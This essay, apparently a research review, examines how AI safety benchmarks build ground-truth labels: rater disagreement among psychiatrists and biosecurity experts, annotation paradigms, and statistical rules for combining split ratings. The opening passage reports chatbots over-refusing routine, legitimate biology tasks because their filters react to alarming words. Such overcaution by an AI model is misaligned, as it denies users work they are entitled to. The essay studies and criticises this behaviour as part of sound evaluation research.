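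That rate varied from 7% to 74% across 16 combinations of model and software. Most systems refused Routine tasks more often than the tasks with hidden hazards, largely because companies' filters reacted to alarming words. This is a failure on any view of acceptable risk, so the benchmark can expose bad safeguards even when there is no single right answer.

Wintermute and colleagues do not hold this position consistently. In a second version of the test, the model must say whether a task is acceptable, and the only correct response to a Routine task is to accept it without raising concerns. They also use publication as a reference point, since a system that refuses a Routine task is stricter than scientific journals were. But standards change after publication. The White House's 2026 policy bans federal funding for reviving extinct pathogens, the kind of work a team at the National Institutes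 of Health completed in 2012, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report.

The benchmarks can score similar requests in opposite ways. One Routine task is a request for small proteins that bind to a snake toxin, a step toward an antivenom, and a refusal counts as strictness toward legitimate work. RefusalBench's dual-use tier includes a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and a refusal there improves a model's score.

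### The case for clear items and its cost

Consensus items and legal lists have advantages. If a model fails a prompt that every reviewer considered dangerous, its developer can't easily blame an eccentric rater, and anyone can check whether a substance is on a list. The field also needs a shared standard. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. Marshall and colleagues found that the most permissive model they tested answered 95% of BioTIER's restricted prompts, so one strict company achieves little. Companies could adopt a minimum standard for the clearest dangers without first agreeing on the difficult cases.

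Consensus rules and severity tables based on the law can both mishandle those difficult cases. None of the four iGEM projects involved anything on the lists that trigger a mandatory US review. A consensus rule would probably exclude a prompt about the crop project, since a quarter of the expert reviewers wanted to stop that project. A severity table based on the law would probably rate most questions about it 1 or 2. Such a table could also overrate a question about raising the yield of psilocybin. The drug has long been in the most restricted class of US controlled drugs, which SciHazard puts in its top regulatory tier, so the question could get the maximum severity of 5, even though the experts gave the psilocybin project an average risk of 1.80.

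Lists also lag behind science. Millett and colleagues describe a bacterial strain that causes an anthrax-like disease. Scientists identified it in 2010 and the United States added it to its main list in 2016, but many other lists still omitted it in 2023. In a 2009 survey, more than two thirds of the life scientists who said their work had dual-use potential did research outside the scope of the US policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC). Lists can also be too broad. Some export controls cover all "SARS-related coronaviruses", which could have restricted access to the COVID-19 virus while researchers urgently needed it. Millett and colleagues would keep lists for controlling physical access to organisms, where the law needs a clear boundary, and add rules based on what a biological part or experiment does.

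Experts disagree again when the rules are broader. The 2026 White House policy appears to cover all pathogens instead of a set list, and 虎嗅网 reports that scientists on different sides dislike its wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks it could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert, expects it to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

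A benchmark can use clear items to test a minimum standard and report results on borderline requests separately, as long as it doesn't present the clear-item score as a measure of general judgment. The borderline set would need the independent expert review that Weidener and colleagues call for. Greene and colleagues' results suggest that five reviewers would be too few for it.

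## Whose judgment defines what is safe

Benchmark developers chose the members of every panel described so far. Stanford researchers picked three psychiatrists, Spring Health used its own clinicians, and BioTIER's developers recruited specialists with doctorates. A different panel would have produced different labels, so a developer needs a reason for treating one panel's answers as correct. Professional training can justify this, but only for some of the judgments raters make.

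### Four questions in one label

Judging whether a reply is safe involves four questions: what will happen if someone acts on it, how bad that would be, how much risk is acceptable, and who should decide.

Suppose a user writes late at night that they are tired of everything. The chatbot can keep talking, or it can break off and give the number of a crisis line. Let p be the chance that a person who writes this is in acute danger, and suppose that missing a crisis is k times as bad as escalating for no reason. Escalating then does less expected harm when

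p > 1 / (1 + k)

Suppose two clinicians both put the probability of a crisis at 5%. The first considers a missed crisis 99 times as bad as a needless escalation, so her threshold for escalating is 1% and she wants the reply to give the crisis line. The second considers it only 9 times as bad, which makes his threshold 10%, so he wants the conversation to continue. They therefore give the same reply opposite labels. A third clinician who shares the second's values but puts the probability at 15% would side with the first. A label of "safe" or "unsafe" does not record whether clinicians disagreed about the probability of a crisis or about how bad each error would be.

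Training helps most with estimating p, because psychiatrists have met many people in crisis. But how much authority their predictions deserve depends on how well they have predicted before. Rater A, a psychiatrist in the Stanford study, told Jafari and colleagues that psychiatrists are only 54% accurate at predicting suicide risk, and found it hard to demand far more of a chatbot. Raters also have to guess who the user is. Rater B pointed out that two psychiatrists reading the same reply may picture different patients, one whom the reply would help and one whom it would harm.

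Clinicians and patients each have part of the knowledge needed to judge how bad an outcome would be. A clinician has seen what years of untreated psychosis do to a person, and a patient may know what it is like to confide in someone and be given only a phone number.

Professional training doesn't give experts special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. Psychiatrists accept risks on their patients' behalf every day, but they can talk to the patient and follow up, and they can lose their license if they are negligent. A psychiatrist who scores a chatbot's reply to an invented user can't talk to the user or follow up, and is unlikely to lose their license over a negligent score. Who should decide how much risk is acceptable is a question of law and politics that expertise alone can't settle.

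### The case for experts, affected people, public rules and plural standards

The best argument for expert authority is that people often fail to recognize harms they have never seen. A warm reply that plays along with a delusion may look kind to someone who has never met a person with psychosis. Such conversations are also rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The argument's weakness is that experts trusted to judge consequences can easily end up deciding how much risk is acceptable too, without anyone noticing. Jafari and colleagues write that relying only on clinicians gives them the power to define the correct response and leaves the conflict of values unresolved.

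Patients, caregivers, peer support specialists and community health workers may judge chatbots differently. People who will suffer from a chatbot's mistakes have a strong claim to say which mistakes they would rather risk, and they know how it feels to receive its replies. Researchers who study abusive language have sought out such judgments. Arora and colleagues (2020) asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them, and Talat (2016) recruited feminist activists as well as crowdworkers.

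Affected people also disagree with one another. The parent of a suicidal teenager may want an alert that the teenager would experience as a betrayal. Representing affected people also takes many raters, which limits how many items researchers can have rated. Sap and colleagues (2021) collected ratings of toxic language from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. In biosecurity nearly everyone is affected, so representing them looks much like ordinary politics.

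One argument for having an accountable body, such as a regulator, set and publish the rule is that people can read it, know what to expect, object to it and vote for someone who will change it. A long internal rulebook can also make decisions consistent, but outsiders cannot challenge rules they have not seen. Facebook's moderators, for example, followed guidelines of about 300 pages, which a whistleblower passed to the press in 2021. An accountable body can still overlook minorities or write rules that fall behind the science, as pathogen lists have.

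Supporters of plural standards would let a benchmark report results under several thresholds or sets of values. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, scored ten models on 809 measures of how chatbots affect people. The models' ranking changed with the age of the simulated user and the weight given to each measure. A parent choosing for a child and an adult choosing for themselves could therefore reasonably prefer different models. The approach works best when the person who chooses the standard also bears the risk. An adult can reasonably choose a chatbot that gives fewer warnings, but not one that gives freer answers about pathogens, because those answers could endanger strangers. A general-purpose chatbot also needs default behavior for users it has no information about.

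The four positions conflict less if each group makes only the judgments it is best placed to make. Experts would estimate what is likely to happen, and affected people would help judge how bad it would be. An accountable body would set the limit for risks to others, and users would have some choice over risks to themselves. Raters can probably separate these judgments if a developer asks for them separately. SciHazard's raters, for example, agreed more about what a reply added to public knowledge than about how harmful it was overall. This division fails for people in a crisis, whose choices about their own risk may reflect illness.

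### Enforcing a rule or recording beliefs

After choosing the raters, a developer has to decide whether to ask for their own opinions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of labeling data. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one belief that the developer wrote into the guidelines. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey.

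Whether annotators should follow one set of rules or give their own opinions depends on the dataset's purpose. A company enforcing a content policy needs labels that follow the policy, whereas a researcher studying what different people consider hateful needs annotators' honest opinions. Röttger and colleagues argue that most developers chose neither approach and produced datasets that neither apply one view consistently nor clearly show which views people hold.

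The choice of scheme also determines how to interpret disagreement between raters. Under a prescriptive scheme, disagreement means that a rater made a mistake or that the guidelines need work. Under a descriptive scheme, it may reflect the differences in judgment that the developer wanted to find, but it may also come from a rater's carelessness.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

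| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

As measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, the group with the short definition agreed no more than the group giving personal opinions. The two groups also disagreed about much the same posts. Raters who get a definition without detailed guidance seem to fall back on their own views, even when asked to apply criteria. As with VERA-MH, the high agreement under detailed guidelines does not show that the raters endorsed the guidelines.

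The psychiatrist study falls between the two schemes, because its rubric described every score level but left room for personal standards. Its low agreement could therefore mean that the psychiatrists applied a shared rule inconsistently, or that the study accurately recorded their differing opinions.

Even in prescriptive datasets, annotators usually do not record which guideline they relied on for an item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out. If they did, a developer could see whether two raters had read the same guideline differently or applied different ones. The paper proposes storing the guidelines along with the label.

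A better definition of safety may not end the dispute. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts are "essentially contested", meaning that people keep disputing their proper use, with good reasons on each side. His examples included art, democracy and social justice. People usually mean "democratic" as praise. Democracy also has several parts, such as elections and equality, which people rank differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as democratic. Each side knows that others reject its ranking and defends its own use of the term against theirs.

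"Safe", when applied to a chatbot's reply, fits much of Gallie's description of an essentially contested concept. It expresses approval, and it covers avoiding injury, giving useful help and being honest about what a machine can do, which the three psychiatrists weighted differently. It fits less well with Gallie's requirement that rivals trace their views to a shared original example, because chatbots are too new to have an obvious one. Not every safety question is contested in his sense, and a developer who calls a badly worded criterion "essentially contested" is making an excuse. Gallie did not conclude that all uses of a contested concept are equally good. But if he is right about such concepts, a developer who enforces one definition of safety has made a decision and should defend it instead of presenting the definition as a discovery.

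### What non-expert raters disagree about

Two datasets collected opinions from many ordinary people instead of a few experts. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For the more detailed of its two parts, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most datasets.

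The developers wanted equal numbers of raters in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity. They came close on ethnicity, with 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters, but not on age, since 49 of the 104 belonged to Generation Z. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while White raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer, so which group agreed most internally depends on the measure. Groups this small give only rough estimates for a population. If half of 22 raters call a conversation unsafe, the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points.

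Each of the 350 conversations also has a label from a trust and safety expert, whose job is to enforce a platform's rules. The developers call the expert labels "gold" and the crowd's labels "platinum", so users of the dataset can compare the two and need not assume that the expert is right. The raters gave their own opinions, but the company shaped their answers by choosing the questions. These covered harm, bias and misinformation, but also whether the chatbot had promoted a brand or a celebrity, which is a matter of company policy.

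*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) deliberately looked for disagreement. A language model rewrote 5,692 prompts at 11 levels of harm, from harmless to clearly dangerous, and a search algorithm then selected 150 prompts, mostly from the middle of the range. One is a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. A hundred people in the United States rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100 according to their own values and answered questions about their background, moral views, empathy and knowledge of AI.

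The content of the prompts predicted the ratings much better than the raters' traits did. Features such as child harm, self-harm and crime explained about 27% of the variance, while demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Raters tended to see more harm if they had experienced more toxic behavior online or used social media more, and less if they were male, liberal or more educated. Ethnicity, income, religion and sexual orientation had no significant effect on their own, but some of them mattered for particular topics. For example, ethnicity and sexual orientation, as well as political affiliation, each affected how strongly people reacted to child harm.

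Li, Mire and colleagues argue that 2% is still a systematic signal and that the study's design limited how large it could be, since most of the variation lies between prompts. But with a figure this small, developers who use the common method of balancing a panel by age, sex and ethnicity can't assume that it covers the range of views on safety, because people with the same background often disagree. Recruiting by experience, such as having used a crisis line, might work better, though PluriHarms did not test this.

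Even added together, the shares for prompts and traits leave most of the variance unexplained. Some of the rest must reflect personal values, and some is probably noise. Nobody rated a prompt twice, and the typical participant finished the whole session in 65 minutes, or at most 25 seconds per prompt.

The disagreement was large. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same data, gives the example of a request about secretly favoring job applicants from prestigious universities, which received ratings from 0 to 100, with an average of 51. According to the study's figures, using a prompt's average rating to predict each person's rating would be off by about 21 points on average. The study's own model, which also uses a profile of each person, was off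 by 17.

Li, Mire and colleagues had found a similar benefit from personalization. GPT-4.1's average error in predicting a person's ratings fell from 25 points to 20 when it was given 100 of that person's ratings instead of examples of the group's average ratings. That supports the case for plural standards, but some of the gain may come from learning whether a person tends to use high or low numbers, which has little to do with values. The method may also be impractical, because few users would rate 100 prompts before using a chatbot.

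The results also offer some support for expert authority. After the model accounted for other features, raters judged prompts associated with psychological harm less harmful than the rest. Li, Mire and colleagues infer that people give more weight to immediate physical dangers than to psychological or institutional ones. Clinicians might say that the public underestimates slow psychological damage. The raters might answer that a request about burglary is worse than one that could hurt someone's feelings. PluriHarms records opinions rather than outcomes, so it cannot show who is right.

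Its developers acknowledge other limits. The raters all lived in the United States and worked in English, and they judged prompts instead of replies. The selection of prompts also emphasizes borderline cases, so people would probably disagree less about ordinary requests to a chatbot.

### How an expert's practice becomes an answer key

Sociologists and information researchers have studied how labels come to count as the truth. Florian Jaton observed a computer science laboratory for *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2021). The team wanted a program that could find the important parts of a picture. They first had to collect pictures and have people mark the important parts, then they judged the program by how well it reproduced those marks. What counted as a correct result therefore depended on choices the team made before writing the program.

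*Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (Muller et al., 2021) studied teams in which domain experts did the labeling. Some teams fixed their categories in advance, some revised them in rounds, and some improvised. The finished dataset may look much the same in all three cases, so a later user can't tell a carefully considered category from an improvised one.

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) follows a US hospital's evaluation of five AI tools for radiology. The tools' reported accuracy was high, but they did worse than expected when the hospital tried them. The paper explains the gap by distinguishing experts' "know-what", the knowledge they can state as an answer, from their "know-how", the way they reach a judgment in practice. A radiologist may read a scan together with the patient's history and other tests, and may look for more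 evidence when unsure, but a label records only the answer.

Clinicians' judgment may deserve somewhat less authority when they rate chatbots than when they treat patients, because a rater sees only a written exchange. Jafari and colleagues point out that clinicians in practice rely on body language, posture and long acquaintance with a patient. Existing guidelines on suicide risk also assume continuing care rather than a single written reply. Rater A noted that reassurance may feel supportive today but delay treatment for years, which nobody can see in one exchange.

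### Who recruits the experts and who can overrule them

The company that builds a chatbot often chooses the experts who judge it. OpenAI has published more about its panels than many other developers. In a 2025 account, it described a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries, more than 170 of whom worked on ChatGPT's mental health replies. Some wrote ideal replies, some rated the models' replies and some gave general advice. OpenAI did not explain there how it selected or paid the experts.

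OpenAI defines the possible harms and begins to measure them before it asks outside experts to review its definitions and policies. The experts can correct the definitions, but the company has already decided which problems are on the list. The company's headline figure, a reduction of 65% to 80% in unsatisfactory replies, measures compliance with its own written description of good behavior. Clinicians who compared more than 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 and older models found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The two sets of figures use different conversations and baselines, so the gap between them doesn't show that the company's standard was easier to meet.

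OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which it calls fair reliability. HealthBench's physicians agreed about as often. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if OpenAI's clinicians considered half of the replies undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they considered a fifth undesirable. In its account, OpenAI does not explain how it resolved these disagreements.

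OpenAI's later *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that ChatGPT keeps about earlier signs of danger, such as suicidal remarks, and uses in later conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists from the network helped decide when ChatGPT should write a note and how long it should use it, but the article doesn't report how often they agreed. They know how long a past crisis remains relevant to a person's risk. But the decision also affects privacy, and on that they have no more authority than the people whose remarks the notes record.

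OpenAI's benchmarks also depend on experts it recruited. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians helped build that test. OpenAI therefore ran the project, recruited the physicians and tested its own models, which scored higher than physicians did, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. More than 80 licensed experts worked on a newer test, described in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The announcement also has a section on users' perspectives, which suggests that the company does not see clinicians as the only source of knowledge. Spring Health has likewise launched a benchmark, VERA-MH, for the whole industry.

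A clear test of experts' authority is whether they can stop the company that consults them. In October 2025 OpenAI set up a council of outside specialists on well-being, and wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". The same month its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the council unanimously opposed the plan when OpenAI briefed it in January 2026. OpenAI had already told the members that it intended to go ahead.

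The council's objections were mostly predictions that some users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age check. Evidence supported the second prediction. The check at one point mistook about 12% of underage users for adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The council's expertise carries less weight on whether adults should be free to take the risk of dependence. The council had no power to decide whether the feature launched, but it may have influenced the outcome. OpenAI shelved the feature in March 2026 after pushback from staff, investors and advisers, as The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports.

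Outside groups can apply their own standards, though they often need the companies' help. In 2026, Transluce, which evaluates AI systems independently, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized information about how people use their chatbots, and three companies gave it special access. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens the same year and called it an unacceptable risk. OpenAI had put specialists in youth development on its council. A company and a child safety group can consult equally good experts and still set different limits, because calling a risk unacceptable involves deciding how much risk to allow as well as assessing how much there is.

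### How the choice of experts distributes harm

Each possible limit harms different people. Suppose 1,000 people send the late-night message about being tired of everything, and 50 of them are in acute danger. If the chatbot always breaks off and gives a crisis line, it interrupts 950 people who only wanted to talk, but if it always continues, it may fail the 50 in danger. Rater A, who is concerned with direct harm, and rater B, who is concerned with keeping people engaged, could choose differently. A developer who recruits more psychiatrists like one of them is therefore also choosing which group of users bears more of the risk.

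Jafari and colleagues argue that these burdens follow existing inequalities. A person with a therapist loses little when a chatbot ends a conversation, but a person who can't afford one may lose the only support available that night. Lenient standards can also cause harm, since people in acute crisis may get sympathy when they need urgent help. The researchers likewise argue that strict reminders that the chatbot is not a professional may prevent people from relying on it too much, but drive away those who depend on easily available support.

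A panel drawn from one profession can misjudge how common each kind of harm is, even if its members have no bias toward any group of users, because their work exposes them to some harms more than others. An emergency psychiatrist meets people whose crises somebody missed, but rarely meets those who stopped asking for help after being referred elsewhere too many times. Peer support workers may see more of the second group.

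The argument that the choice of experts affects who is harmed is logically sound, because any rule for uncertain cases reduces one kind of error by allowing more of another. It is unknown how large the effects are or whether poorer users bear more of them. Jafari and colleagues did not follow any real users. A company could compare two escalation policies among consenting users and ask them some weeks later whether they had found help. Clinicians would have to monitor such a trial closely, and people who have been through a crisis should have a say in what counts as a good result.

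## Ways to turn split ratings into a label or a score

The way a developer combines a panel's ratings can determine which of two models looks safer. Suppose three experts judge ten replies from each model and flag the ones they consider unsafe. Three of model X's replies get one flag each, and a fourth gets a flag from all three experts. Two of model Y's replies get two flags each. The other replies get no flags.

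| Rule | Model X | Model Y | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 of 10 unsafe | 2 of 10 unsafe | X |
| Unsafe if any expert flags it | 4 of 10 unsafe | 2 of 10 unsafe | Y |
| Mean (share of all 30 possible flags) | 20% | 13% | Y |
| Drop split replies | 1 of 7 unsafe | 0 of 8 unsafe | Y |

A developer could defend any of these rules, but each depends on assumptions about why experts disagree and which mistakes matter most.

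### Votes, vetoes, averages and deletions

A majority vote works best when each reply has a correct label, each expert is right more often than not, and the experts make their mistakes independently. One person's mistake then rarely decides a label. For example, in *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten people judged whether each chatbot reply in a sample broke a given rule. Individual answers matched the benchmark's label 72.6% of the time, and the majority's answer matched it 82.7% of the time, counting ties as misses. If mismatches had been independent and equally likely on every reply, the majority would have matched about 89% of the time. The shortfall suggests that on some replies most people read the rule differently from the language model that produced the labels.

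A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was, so Model X's three single flags don't affect its score. A single flag may come from a misreading, as *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges about the 2–1 splits in a hate speech dataset, or from the only expert who noticed a sign of an eating disorder. Yu and colleagues warn that majority votes can erase minority views and mismeasure harm to the people most exposed to it. They cite Ali and colleagues, who found that men rated the same chatbot replies as less toxic than women did, so a panel's mix of men and women could change its majority label.

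Close votes also make rankings fragile. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) shows that when one vote decides a label, scoring the models with a random subset of the raters can change their order. Each of model Y's two unsafe labels depends on one vote, and at least one expert flagged both replies. If a more lenient colleague had taken that expert's place, Y's count could have fallen from 2 to 0. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), language models labeled items from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and any two of them disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items. The paper roughly estimates that a new group of human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 of the dataset's labels.

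Labeling a reply unsafe if any expert flags it makes missing a danger less likely, which may be sensible for suicide risk. But the strictest expert then sets the standard. In the Stanford study, Psychiatrist C gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5 on boundaries, so with a pass mark of 3, at least 92% would fail regardless of the other two psychiatrists' ratings. The rule also becomes stricter as the panel grows. If each expert has an independent 10% chance of flagging a harmless reply, at least one of three experts will flag it 27% of the time, and at least one of nine 61% of the time.

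The choice between a majority vote and an any-flag rule can depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the share of experts who flag a reply is a fair estimate of the chance that it is dangerous, and a missed danger is c times as bad as a false alarm. It is then better to fail the reply when that chance exceeds 1 / (1 + c). A majority vote fits c = 1, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad, and few people would accept that for suicide. If c is greater than 2, one flag out of three is enough to fail a reply. This reasoning does not hold when experts agree on what will happen but disagree about how much risk is acceptable, because the share of flags then measures opinion instead of probability.

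Averaging uses every rating, so X's single flags count. It also gives three single flags the same weight as one unanimous verdict, although the latter is probably better evidence of a real danger. On a scale from 1 to 5, averaging assumes that the steps are equal. It also hides disagreement, since scores of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as scores of 1, 3 and 5. Experts who use more of the scale have more influence on rankings. C gave nearly every reply the same boundary score, so C's ratings lower most averages by a similar amount but barely affect the rankings.

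A developer who drops items on which experts disagree assumes that those items are faulty or not worth measuring. BioTIER's developers dropped such prompts before testing any model. When the items are a model's replies, dropping them can reward unclear behavior. Two of three experts considered two of Y's replies unsafe, but Y gets a perfect score when split replies are dropped.

Dropping split ratings can also make an automated judge look more accurate. In *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents that carry out long computer tasks, two annotators labeled 216 records of agents' behavior. They agreed on 210, and the automated judge gave the same label on 202 of those, or 96.2%. The researchers left the six splits out of this comparison but kept them in the benchmark. Counting those six as misses would lower the figure to 93.5%. The difference would be much larger on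 a set like VERA-MH's, where a quarter of the labels were not unanimous.

### Weighting experts by estimated accuracy

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating raters' error rates and the correct labels together, without an answer key. *STABLEVAL* uses a model of the same type. The calculation starts from the assumption that every rater is nearly always right, which produces labels close to a majority vote. It then compares each rater's answers with those labels to estimate how often the rater flags unsafe items and how often they flag safe ones. It uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is unsafe, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

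With two possible labels, the calculation for one item is

odds that it is unsafe = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

The prior odds reflect how common unsafe items are. Each expert's L is the chance of that expert's rating if the item is unsafe, divided by the chance of the same rating if the item is safe.

The same flags can make either model look safer, depending on how often the experts miss unsafe replies and wrongly flag safe ones. Suppose 10% of replies are unsafe, and every expert catches 80% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The odds that a reply with one flag is unsafe are 1/9 × 0.8/0.1 × 0.2/0.9 × 0.2/0.9, or 0.044, which is a probability of about 4%. Two flags give 61% and three give 98%. Adding the probabilities for each model's ten replies gives 1.12 expected unsafe replies for X and 1.23 for Y, so X looks slightly safer. If the experts instead catch only half of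 the unsafe replies but wrongly flag just 2% of the safe ones, a reply with one flag has a 42% chance of being unsafe. The totals are then 2.35 for X and 2.06 for Y, so Y looks safer.

Bonagiri and colleagues put these probabilities directly into a system's score instead of rounding each one to a label, so a single vote can't abruptly flip how an item is scored. They argue that with enough items the ranking stops depending on which raters took part, provided the model is correct, which requires that every item has a hidden true label and that raters' mistakes are independent once that label is fixed.

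Experts who apply different standards don't meet that condition. Suppose expert C raised all three of X's single flags and passed the two replies that A and B flagged for Y. Against the majority labels, A and B made no mistakes on the 20 replies, while C missed two of the three unsafe replies and wrongly flagged three of the 17 safe ones. The method will give C's judgment little weight, whether C was careless or had a different view of good care. This is sensible for a question with a factual answer, such as whether a dose exceeds the licensed maximum, but when the standard itself is disputed, it settles the dispute in the majority's favor and records the disagreement as a difference in accuracy.

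Without such assumptions, the ratings establish much less. Corrada-Emmanuel gives an example in which two judges compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the first, the second or a tie. How often each judge chose each option is enough to prove that at least one judge was right less than about 46% of the time on at least one option, whatever the correct answers were, but not to show which judge it was.

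### Keeping the disagreement in the score

A soft label records the spread of ratings instead of one answer. X's replies with one flag each get 0.33, its reply with three flags gets 1, and Y's two flagged replies each get 0.67. Averaging these labels gives the same 20% and 13% as before, but a developer can also report how many replies fall at each level. Ratings from three experts are weak evidence of how their profession would judge a reply. If one of three flags it, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar experts who would flag it runs from about 1% to 91%. DICES, with 104 ratings per conversation, can support much more precise soft labels. Even then, a soft label does not separate mistakes from differences in outlook or show who dissented.

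Jafari and colleagues place their recommendations in a line of work that includes the "perspectivist" approach of Cabitza and colleagues, who argue that a dataset should preserve disagreement as information. One way to preserve it is to ask experts to state their clinical outlook before rating, then report a separate score for each outlook. If C raised X's three single flags and passed both of Y's flagged replies, the scores would be as follows.

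| Unsafe replies according to | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Expert B | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Expert C | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Experts A and B would choose X, and expert C would choose Y. If each expert had instead raised one of X's single flags, all three would have counted two unsafe replies for X, and the disagreement would look more like scattered individual judgments. The soft labels are the same in both cases.

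Reporting a separate score for each outlook works only if experts can describe their outlook in advance and that description predicts their ratings. It also requires several experts for each outlook. A company deciding whether to release a model still has to choose one of the scores or combine them.

In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, the developer makes that choice explicitly. The developer trains a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item. They then specify a jury, such as four psychiatrists, four crisis-line workers and four former patients, and combine the predicted votes of annotators who fit the description. In the example, a jury with one seat for each expert, deciding by majority, would find 1 unsafe reply from X and 2 from Y, and so rate X safer. A jury with two people like C and one like A would find 4 unsafe replies from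 X and none from Y, and so rate Y safer.

Jury learning depends on knowing who gave each label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* notes that HateXplain, the dataset it studies, lacks the annotator information the method needs. The predicted votes can also be wrong. On PluriHarms, even a model given a profile of each person predicted their harm ratings with an average error of 17 points out of 100. A developer with only three psychiatrists has very little data for predicting how a differently composed panel of psychiatrists would vote.

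### What more experts achieve

Jafari and colleagues write that neither aggregation nor larger annotator pools can resolve the psychiatrists' disagreement. The Spearman–Brown formula helps to test this claim. It is the earlier formula for ICC(2,k), rewritten in terms of r, the reliability of a single rater:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*PainterBench* (2026), a drawing benchmark, rearranges the formula to find how many raters are needed for a reliability of 0.75, which is excellent under Cicchetti's guidelines. The number needed is 3 × (1 − r) / r, rounded up. The table applies the formula to the psychiatrists' scores.

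| Scores | 1 rater | 3 raters | 9 raters | 32 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

Nine psychiatrists would be enough for the pooled scores, and 32 for the boundary scores. The second number is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the single-rater value corresponds to 22 to 56 psychiatrists. With 32, the researchers would have needed 11,520 boundary scores for the 360 replies instead of 1,080.

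The formula has worked well on real data. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, studied 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity. Reliability was 0.59 for one person's ratings and 0.95 for the average of 13. Wong and Paritosh then collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair. The averages from the two sets had a reliability of 0.94, close to what the formula predicted from just two ratings per pair. They recommend reporting both the single-rater and the averaged value, because the first describes the rating process and the second describes the data that people will use. They know of no comparable coefficient for majority votes, so a developer who uses majority labels can't plan the size of a panel this way.

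Adding experts therefore makes the result depend less on who happened to join the panel, but it doesn't make the profession agree. Suppose 40% of psychiatrists would flag a certain reply. By majority vote, a random panel of three would label it unsafe 35% of the time, and a panel of 101 only about 2% of the time. The larger panel would almost always label the reply safe, although 40% of psychiatrists would still disagree. A stable average may also match no expert's standard.

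Jafari and colleagues are right that extra experts can't settle a dispute about standards, but a larger panel can show how large the dispute is, and it makes averages much more reliable. Three psychiatrists are too few to show whether C's view is unusual or shared by a third of the profession. Scores from 100 would show whether opinions form one group, two groups or a continuous range.

The predictions in the table also assume that new raters resemble the existing ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point about its panel of five language models from different companies, whose differences the formula can't average away. If the next 29 psychiatrists all came from one hospital, their average could be stable and still differ from the rest of the profession's.

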